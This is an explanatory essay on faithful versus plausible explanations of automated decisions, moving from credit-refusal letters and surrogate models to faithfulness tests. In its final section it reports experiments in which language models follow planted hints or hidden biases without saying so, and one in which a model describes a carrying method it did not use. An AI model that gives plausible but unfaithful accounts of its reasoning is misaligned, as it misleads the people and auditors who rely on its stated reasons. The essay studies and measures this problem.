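# When a plausible but unfaithful explanation is good enough for accountability

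## What makes an explanation faithful, plausible or both

People who make decisions about others, and organisations that leave such decisions to computer systems, often have to give reasons. Both humans and AI systems can give reasons that sound right but played no part in the decision. Whether this matters depends largely on what the recipient wants to do with the reason.

Suppose Dana, a freelance illustrator, asks a bank for a loan to buy a used car. The bank uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers, to estimate how likely she is to default. Her estimate is above the bank's limit, so the bank turns her down. Her profession made the difference, since a dental hygienist with the same income and debts would have got the loan. A second program then picks the closest entry from a standard checklist, and Dana receives a letter giving the reason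 as "insufficient projected income".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, used almost this example in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). It told lenders that if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, a letter citing projected income would probably breach the lender's legal duty to give specific reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the duty still applies.

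Dana finds the letter convincing because freelance income is uneven. That makes it a *plausible explanation*, one that a reader finds convincing whether or not it is faithful. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced the decision, at a stated level of detail, and Dana's letter does not. The letter is also a *post-hoc explanation* because a separate step produced it after the decision. Post-hoc explanations can be true; for example, the second program might have happened to name her profession.

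A human loan officer in the model's place might turn Dana down out of a vague unease about freelancers but sincerely believe that he was looking at her income. His account would be a *confabulation*, a false account that a person gives of their own reasons without intending to deceive. If he instead knew what moved him and wrote "income" because it looks better on file, Dana would get the same letter, but the stated reason would be a *pretext*, an acceptable reason that hides the real one.

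### Accountability, and the work explanations do in it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Dana's case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a regulator or a court. Dana can also question the bank herself, though she cannot fine it. Bovens allows different parties to ask the questions and impose the consequences. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act. But if nobody can impose consequences, the bank is only providing information. Publishing the model's code would not by itself make the bank accountable either, because no particular forum would have to examine it.

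Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), apply this definition to AI and add that the forum needs a standard to judge by. A court that asks whether the bank discriminated will judge the explanation in the letter by a different standard than an engineer who asks why the model misjudged Dana.

Explanations are used in at least six kinds of oversight work. An official justifies a decision to a court or to the public. A lender tells a refused applicant why. An inquiry assigns blame after something has gone wrong. Engineers look for the error and try to correct it. Doctors explain a recommended treatment to obtain a patient's consent. An auditor examines a whole system for a regulator or the public. Correcting errors fits Bovens's definition only loosely, since the engineers often work for the actor, but the actor may later have to answer for the errors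 they miss.

### Convincing and correct are separate properties

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out the now standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, crediting earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. It defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property, both or neither. Dana's case can illustrate all four combinations if we change what the model based its decision on or what the bank writes.

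| What raised Dana's estimate | Reason in the letter | Faithful? | Plausible to Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed card payments | "Delinquent credit obligations" | Yes | Yes |
| The age of the car | "Age of automobile" | Yes | No |
| Her profession | "Insufficient projected income" | No | Yes |
| Her profession | "Length of residence", after twenty years at one address | No | No |

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rule on credit refusals, requires lenders to disclose the actual reason for a refusal, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Its example of such a reason is "age of automobile". A lender therefore can't give a false reason instead because it sounds more sensible.

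A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most harm, at least when someone relies on it, because an explanation that made no sense would put them on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

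Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce by accident. A developer can train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model. The result will read like what a person would have said, but nothing in that training ties the text to what the model did. Readers can't catch the problem by reading carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

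An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

### Motivating and normative reasons

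Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify. Philosophers of action draw a roughly matching distinction between a *motivating reason*, which is the consideration that actually led to the decision, and a *normative reason*, which is a consideration that would justify the decision whether or not anyone acted on it.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

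A credit model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the motivating reason in Dana's case is whatever changed the model's estimate, which was her profession. An income too small to cover the repayments would have been a normative reason for refusing her. A faithful explanation reports the motivating reason, good or bad. If the bank had refused Dana because of her religion, a letter saying so would be faithful, and it would also be evidence of illegal discrimination.

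Plausibility, by contrast, probably depends more on normative reasons, because readers are more easily convinced by a reason that would have been a good one. Anyone trying to write a convincing letter will therefore drift towards normative reasons. Babic and colleagues think that the standard tools for explaining models are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. They also argue that sound normative reasons are enough for trust, though this is disputed.

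### Surrogate models and chains of thought

The bank usually cannot find the reason by inspecting its model, which may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow. A common workaround is to fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the complex one's answers, and use it to explain them. LIME, a method from 2016, does this for one applicant at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the bank's model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. The bank can then report the inputs with the largest weights. Babic and colleagues compare this kind of approximation to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line stays close to the curve nearby but cannot follow it everywhere, and in the same way, weights that fit one refused applicant will not fit all the others.

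SHAP, from 2017, also produces a sum, but it calculates the terms using a rule for dividing shared costs. In Babic and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob share a $20 ride. If Alice books first, her trip costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his trip costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders makes Alice's share $7.50 and Bob's $12.50. SHAP treats the inputs as the passengers and the model's output as the fare.

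Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer another kind of explanation by writing out reasoning before they answer. This text is called the *chain of thought*. If the bank gave Dana's application to such a model, it might produce a paragraph about uneven freelance earnings and then the word "refuse". The paragraph comes before the answer, so it is not post-hoc. It can even help produce the answer, because the model computes each new word from all the text so far. But the answer may also depend on computation that the text leaves out. The written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation behind the answer, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) puts it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the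 intermediate computations that influenced the output.

### Three levels of faithfulness

An explanation can be called accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and Shanklin and colleagues observe that many explanations don't. For example, a list of factors could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough to produce it on their own. This is why the definition of a faithful explanation includes the words "at a stated level of detail". It is useful to distinguish three levels.

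- *Factor-level faithfulness*: the explanation names the inputs that really counted.
- *Behaviour-level faithfulness*: the explanation correctly predicts how the decision would change if the inputs changed.
- *Mechanism-level faithfulness*: the explanation correctly describes the internal steps that led to the decision.

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how the first two can differ. A model scores applicants in log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets separate effects be added, and higher scores mean more risk. One applicant has a short credit history and is using most of her available credit. Together these add 4 points, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. As in the taxi example, a SHAP-style split gives the full 4 points to whichever of the two linked factors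 comes second, so each averages 2. A letter with room for two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries.

Suppose this applicant was 3.5 points over the bank's limit, and take the sentence "The bank refused the loan because of late payments." It is true at the factor level, because late payments counted and got the largest share. But at the behaviour level, as a prediction that she would have got the loan without them, it is false, because she would still have been half a point over. Paying down her cards, which the letter never mentions, would have removed 4 points and got her the loan.

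An explanation can also be true at the behaviour level but false about the steps that produce the behaviour. "The model adds 4 points when it finds a short history together with heavy card use" predicts the effect of every change to those two inputs. But suppose the network first combines the two inputs into an estimate that the applicant is young, and then adds the points for youth. The outputs are identical, but the explanation is false about the steps. An auditor looking for age discrimination would care a good deal about the difference.

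Researchers who study the insides of neural networks make this last distinction in different terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is "explanatorily" faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also closely match the model's own, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The range matters in practice because an explanation that holds for salaried applicants may fail for freelancers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add that correctly reconstructing every component is enough to recover the behaviour of the whole, but matching the behaviour does not reveal the components.

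Most legal demands for explanation don't require a description of the mechanism. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) says an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes. The first question is at the factor level and the other two are at the behaviour level. The US credit rule requires even less. Under the CFPB interpretation, the lender must accurately describe the factors it scored but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason, even though "too short a period of residence" would tell the applicant more.

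### Leaving things out is not the same as getting them wrong

Every one of these explanations omits something, but Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post, argues that this does not make them all unfaithful. A driver who says that the engine died because he forgot the clutch has skipped nearly all the physics and chemistry of the car, but his explanation is true. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet it explains how gases behave wherever those details make no difference. Where attraction does matter, the law can be badly wrong. It might imply that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion when it would not have. In the post's view, the fault is leaving out details that change where one should intervene. An unfaithful explanation is therefore one that is wrong about the cause,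 at the level it claims to describe.

A faithful explanation can differ only slightly from one that is merely plausible. The CFPB circular discusses a lender that counts only references from banks and similar institutions. If it refuses someone for "insufficient credit references", the phrase is true but incomplete. An applicant who reads it may get a reference from a finance company, which this lender will ignore. Changing one word, to "insufficient bank references", would show her where to get a reference that counts.

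The same rule applies to surrogate models. Dana can learn something true about her own refusal from a simple formula that holds for applications close to hers, even if it would mislead a different applicant. Babic and colleagues therefore seem too quick to dismiss surrogate models as rationalizations on the grounds that they cannot match the original model everywhere. Still, Dana cannot tell from the letter whether the formula holds in her case. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful interpretation of a complex model will ever be found, since any approximation loses information. They would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness, so that people can judge when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

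## Deciding what an explanation must get right, and testing it

Anyone who must decide whether to accept an explanation can work out how faithful it has to be in four steps:

1. Write down what the recipient will do with the explanation.
2. List the claims that must be true for that act to turn out well.
3. Pick the level of faithfulness those claims need.
4. Test the explanation at that level.

The answer to the first step needs to be specific enough that a particular claim follows from it. "Reapply with a bank reference" and "replace the sensor" meet this requirement, but "understand the decision" is too vague.

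### Two pilots

*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) describes two navy pilots, Maverick and Goose, who fly one behind the other with Maverick in front. Goose sometimes has no time to see whether Maverick is slowing down, so he has to know in advance what makes Maverick slow down. Suppose Maverick slows down because the cloud has become too thick, but tells Goose he did it because the gap between them had grown too large. Both are good reasons for slowing down. But when Maverick slows down in the next thick cloud, Goose won't, and they may crash.

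Goose needs to know that the cloud made the difference and roughly how thick it has to be, but not how Maverick judges thickness. So the explanation has to be faithful at the behaviour level.

Now suppose Maverick tells the truth: "I slowed down because the cloud was too thick." Other people at the base might use the same sentence for other purposes.

| Who uses the sentence | What they will do | What must be true | Level needed |
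|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Slow down in the next cloud this thick | Maverick will slow down there too | Behaviour |
| A planner | Add cloud forecasts to the pilots' briefings | Cloud counted in Maverick's decision | Factor |
| A technician | Recalibrate the display that shows cloud | Maverick judged the cloud from the display, not by eye | Mechanism |
| An officer | Check whether the rules allowed him to slow down | The cloud was thick, and the rules allow slowing down in thick cloud | None |

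Babic and Cohen use the pilots to argue against the view that any legitimate reason is enough. The example supports their argument in the case of Goose, who has to predict the next decision. It doesn't settle the officer's case, because the rules allow slowing down in thick cloud whether or not the cloud was why Maverick slowed down.

### How much doubt to accept

No test makes an explanation certain, so the recipient also has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let G be what they gain by acting on a true explanation, and L what they lose by acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. "True" here means that the claims from the second step hold. If the chance of that is p, acting gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when

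p > L / (L + G).

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a faulty sensor causes a machine's false alarms. A new sensor costs $300 and, if the explanation is true, will prevent $1,000 worth of false alarms. G is then $700 and L is $300, so the threshold is 0.30. The engineer should replace the sensor if the explanation has more than a 30% chance of being true, even if it is more likely false than true.

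Goose's stakes are very different. Suppose that trusting Maverick's explanation lets him fly closer and save a little fuel, a gain of 1 unit, while trusting a false explanation leads to a near miss that ends the mission, a loss of 20. His threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. If he counts a collision as a loss of 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.9999, and he would do better to keep his distance than to look for a better explanation.

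*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is good advice for Goose. But people usually have to act without knowing whether the explanation is faithful, and the engineer can risk finding out by trying it.

How convincing the explanation sounds should change p only if convincing explanations from that source have been true more often, since the formula has no separate term for it.

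### Why an average can mislead

The recipient rarely knows p for the explanation they received. More often they know an average, such as the share of past explanations that turned out to be true.

Suppose 960 of Maverick's last 1,000 explanations were true, or 96%, just above Goose's threshold of 95%. All 40 false ones came from the 100 flights in thick cloud, so only 60% of the explanations for those flights were true. If Goose acts on every explanation, he gains 900 units in clear air and loses 740 in cloud. He would do much better to ignore Maverick's explanations of cloudy flights.

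The average misleads even more if mistakes also do more harm in cloud. Suppose acting on a false explanation loses 30 units there and 20 elsewhere. Averaged over all flights, the loss from a false explanation is 21 units, which puts the threshold at 21/22, or about 0.955. The 96% average still passes, yet acting on every explanation now loses 240 units in total.

Real explanations can cluster in this way too. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) studied cases where language models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint in the question. According to one language-model judge, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason in 69.7% of cases overall, but in 53.9% when the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. A recipient should therefore ask for a separate rate for each kind of case that matters, and compare each rate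 with its own threshold.

### Removing the cited inputs, or keeping only them

When an explanation lists factors, testers can take those factors away and see what happens to the model's score, for example the probability it gives to its answer. They can also do the reverse and keep only the cited factors. The two measures are:

- removal drop = score with all inputs − score without the cited inputs
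- retention drop = score with all inputs − score with only the cited inputs

Researchers call the first comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. A faithful list should have a large removal drop and a small retention drop.

Suppose the score with all inputs is 0.90. If it falls only to 0.85 when testers remove the cited inputs, the model hardly needed them. If it falls to 0.30, the model depended on them heavily. If the score is still 0.88 when only the cited inputs are left, they were almost enough on their own.

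A small removal drop doesn't prove that the model ignored the cited inputs, because another input may have produced the same effect. If either of two smoke detectors can set off an alarm and both detect smoke, disconnecting one changes nothing, although both were working. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem for a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad.

Removal can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a sentence full of gaps, and the score may fall because the input is strange. Neither measure shows how the decision would change if an input took a different value, so a good result supports the explanation mainly at the factor level.

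Similar tests exist for a chain of thought. Testers can replace the whole text with three dots and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead gives only the reasoning to a second model and measures how uncertain that model is about the answer. If it is nearly certain, the reasoning is enough to support the answer, but the first model may not have got its answer from the reasoning.

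### Agreement between a surrogate and the original

The obvious test of a surrogate model is to run it and the original on the same cases and measure the percentage in which they give the same answer.

A stricter version, called infidelity, compares the predicted and actual changes in the score when an input is altered. If the surrogate predicts that an alteration will lower the score by 0.10, but the original's score falls by 0.40, the error is 0.30 and its square is 0.09. Testers average these squared errors over many alterations, and a lower average is better.

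An explanation can match a model's decisions in most cases and still be very wrong for some people. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a neural network to choose students by their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The school explains the network's decisions with a straight-line formula. For applicants with an LSAT score around 165, the two agree almost perfectly. For those with 175, the formula implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires 3.4. If few applicants score that high, this error barely lowers the overall agreement rate, but an applicant with a 175 and a 3.1 average who relies on the formula will be rejected.

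Agreement also doesn't show that the surrogate's reason is the real one. In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why he was refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The clerk's rule fits the morning's decisions, but a rule about blue T-shirts could have fitted them just as well if everyone who got parole had also worn one.

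The comparison is a little unfair to surrogate methods. Testers can run a model again on an altered case, whereas the clerk cannot ask the judge to decide the same case again with the prisoner in a different shirt. LIME, a surrogate method that queries the model on altered copies of one case, could show that the shirt makes no difference. Agreement is therefore better evidence when testers check it on new cases, including some in which the possible reasons would lead to different decisions.

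### Gain in predicting behaviour

If an explanation is faithful at the behaviour level, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. A language model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

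gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has closed 9 points of the 30-point gap to 100%, so the gain is 0.30. If accuracy falls to 64%, the gain is −0.20 and the explanation has misled the predictor. A gain of 0.30 does not mean the explanation has a 30% chance of being true. For someone like Goose, the figure to compare with the threshold is 79%, because that is how often predictions made with the explanation were right.

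The result depends on which similar cases the testers pick. If each case differs from the original in only one respect, testers can't tell whether the explanation captures how factors combine. If a language model generates the changes, the resulting patients may be medically implausible. And if the cases are too different, the explanation may not cover them. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

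They also used five different predictors, since a weak predictor may not benefit from a good explanation. The explanations improved predictions on average, but about 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a task about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, such misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people had different levels of education.

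Because the test looks only at behaviour, a high gain says little about mechanism.

### Changing the model's internal state

To test a claim about mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, which they treat as concepts. They ran each model on a question twice, once answering directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and listed the concepts active at the answer in both runs. Then they subtracted those shared concepts from the model's internal state in the direct run and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30, for example, would mean that the direct answer depended heavily on concepts that were also active after the reasoning.

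Random damage to a model's internal state might also lower the probability, so the researchers removed the same number of concepts that were active in only one of the two runs. This had almost no effect. They also found that counting shared concepts is a poor substitute for removing them. When the overlap was above average, a large effect on the answer was only about 8% more likely than usual. The effect also varied a lot between the model's layers, so a result from one layer may not hold for another.

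This test requires access to the model's internals, which an outside party often lacks, and the autoencoder only approximates them. The test also doesn't check what the written reasoning says. In one case study, some of the concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the text. A model can therefore do well on this test and still leave out the factor the recipient needs to know.

### Why accepted tests disagree

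Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked language models' explanations of their own answers by two published measures of faithfulness. The measures often disagreed, so which explanations were selected as "most faithful" depended on the measure used. Shanklin and colleagues show that such disagreement can occur even when nobody has made a mistake.

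They construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing a single input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. Three explanations, here called A, B and C, each give every input an importance value, and the two inputs with the highest values count as cited.

| Explanation | Cited inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Retention drop (low is better) | Removal drop (high is better) |
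|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test because the inputs interact. Input 1 has the largest effect when only one input changes, but inputs 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without inputs 3 and 4. Explanation A is exactly right about the effects of changing one input at a time. Explanation B cites the pair that best preserves the score on its own, and Explanation C cites the pair whose removal lowers the score most.

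Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreements between tests are of this kind, because a list of inputs can be read as more than one claim. They rewrite eight published tests to show that each involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the intended use of the explanation should guide these choices, which are made at the second step of the four-step procedure. Someone who can change only one input should use infidelity. Someone who wants to know whether a decision would stay the same without two disputed documents should remove both.

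The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of test. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model ranked first of twelve under one method and seventh under another. This is again partly because the methods check different claims. The first searched for phrases that mention the hint, while the third required the hint to have served as a reason for the answer.

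But some tests are bad at measuring what they are meant to measure. This is hard to prove because nobody knows a language model's true reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all current measures as proxies and recommends using several.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around the problem by editing the facts models rely on. They edited one version of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first and an unfaithful one for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher. All seven tests they tried often failed to do better than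 chance. The main experiments used two fairly small models and explanations written to fit the edits, so the tests might do better elsewhere. Still, a test that fails on these cases deserves little trust when nobody knows which explanation is faithful.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives an example of how a test can go wrong. To detect whether the model bypassed its written reasoning, one of the paper's measures blocks the model's access to part of the text and records how far the answer probabilities shift. For a model trained to repair faulty code, the result depended strongly on how uncertain the model already was about its answer.

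A test helps the recipient only if true explanations pass it more often than false ones. Suppose Goose thinks Maverick's explanation is 80% likely to be true, and a test passes 90% of true explanations and 30% of false ones. Of 100 such explanations, 72 true ones and 6 false ones will pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that the explanation is true to 72/78, or about 92%, still short of the 95% Goose needs. If true and false explanations pass equally often, the probability stays at 80% whatever the result.

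### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. Many of these tests check whether altering the input changes the answer. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, and even a trivial edit, such as deleting a comma, can change the answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on knowledge stored during training. Some models still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

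The first two problems call for better controls. Testers can run each prompt many times and count how often the answer changes with no edit or after a harmless one. Changes should count as evidence only when they happen more often than that. Herrewijnen and colleagues also ask testers to account for this variation.

Stored knowledge is harder to deal with. A model may use the emotional words when they are present and fall back on stored knowledge when they are removed. Its answer would then stay the same, and an explanation citing those words would look unfaithful even though the model had used them. Removing the words is therefore not enough to show whether the explanation is unfaithful.

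The prediction test of Mayne and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it compares complete records and removes nothing. It runs each model only once per question, so random variation affects its results. However, that variation makes the model harder to predict with or without the explanation, so it is more likely to hide a gain than to create one.

Some tests add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the reasoning may only be incomplete. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed this test passed another one. One model's chance of mentioning the professor at least once rose to almost 90% when it was given 16 attempts at the same question,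 which suggests that many of its omissions were a matter of brevity. Extra attempts made little difference for hints placed in the question's metadata.

The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model's reasoning is any guide to its computation than to a recipient, who usually gets one explanation rather than sixteen. If the recipient's next action depends on the missing factor, an incomplete explanation can do as much harm as a false one.

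## What experiments show about language models explaining themselves

When a language model explains itself, the same system produces both the decision and the stated reasons for it. Nobody has a record of the model's real reasoning, so researchers often introduce an influence whose effect on the decision they can measure, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early experiment of this kind in 2023. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, prompts with solved example questions in which the correct answer was always the same letter, such as B. The models often picked B for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. When the pattern pointed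 to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something similar on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Its researchers put an answer in the prompt and measured how often models that used it reported doing so. Barez and colleagues report rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

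Hint tests have become harder to run because newer models follow planted hints less often. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's published notes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations" for faithful reasoning. Hint tests also check only whether the model mentions one influence on its answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to compare its explanation with the steps that led to the answer.

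### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces part of the network with a more readable imitation made of 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then follow which features activate which others on the way to the answer.

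Two chains of features ran side by side:

1. The rough path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated one for a sum near 92.
2. The exact path found the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

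The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do sums through a separate process that adjusts the network until the answers come out right, so its explanations need not match its method.

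Since the features belong to an imitation of the model, the researchers checked that they also matter in the original. The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The missing year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as the tracing implied.

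The carrying story is false about the mechanism, but it names the right inputs, the digits of the two numbers, and predicts the right answer to almost any other sum. The difference would show only in the mistakes, since someone who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a model whose rough estimate came out too high could answer 105. Barez and colleagues classify such explanations as incomplete rather than false, but that seems too generous here, because "carried the 1" describes a step that the tracing did not find.

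In another case from the same study, which Barez and colleagues retell, the explanation left out the input that mattered. The prompt set a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that gave a cosine of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. Tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 and picked 0.8 to reach it. A reader who trusted the derivation would expect the same answer without the suggestion, so this explanation fails at the factor and behaviour levels too.

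### Influences that models leave out

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran the hint test on 11 models from late 2025, in 9,154 trials. The multiple-choice questions came from a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One type of hint read, "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." When the prompt only told the models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. He concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

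These numbers support a weaker conclusion. The 79% silence rate includes all the trials in which a model ignored the hint and answered correctly. If a model correctly answers what GDP stands for, its explanation hardly needs to mention a tag that gets it wrong. By Mehta's counts, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 of the 3,819 main-experiment trials that did not ask them to report hints, or about one in ten. Some of those answers must have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. The later "yes" is also weak evidence, because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, and a model could find it then.

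He also tried to get the models to disclose more. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them brought the disclosure rate to 100% in the main experiment, but with the same instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. If half of all questions contained a hint, a reported hint would be real only about 59% of the time. In a separate comparison, the instruction also raised the share of wrong hints that models followed from 29.5% to 53.2% and lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%.

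Hints like these rarely turn up in real decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that do. They had seven models decide on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model read a few of the applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the researchers produced two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They classed a factor as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

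One of the hidden biases was religion in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 in 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive when it refused one, but as outweighed by other strengths when it approved the other.

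Most of the effects were about this size. In hiring, several models slightly favoured women and applicants with names that suggested they were Black, and one model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. The models also cited many of the factors that influenced them. The researchers list every factor that was a hidden bias in at least one model. In 83% of the cases where one of these factors did not count as a hidden bias in another model, it was excluded because that model cited it too often. Each version of an application got only one answer, so some individual decisions will have changed by chance. The evidence for a bias is that more decisions changed in one direction than in the other.

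If such a model assessed an application from Dana, the illustrator from the first section, she could not discover the bias by reading its reasoning about her case. What it said about her debts would be accurate, but it might have approved another applicant with the same debts. Only a comparison of many paired applications reveals the difference.

### Reports that follow the wording

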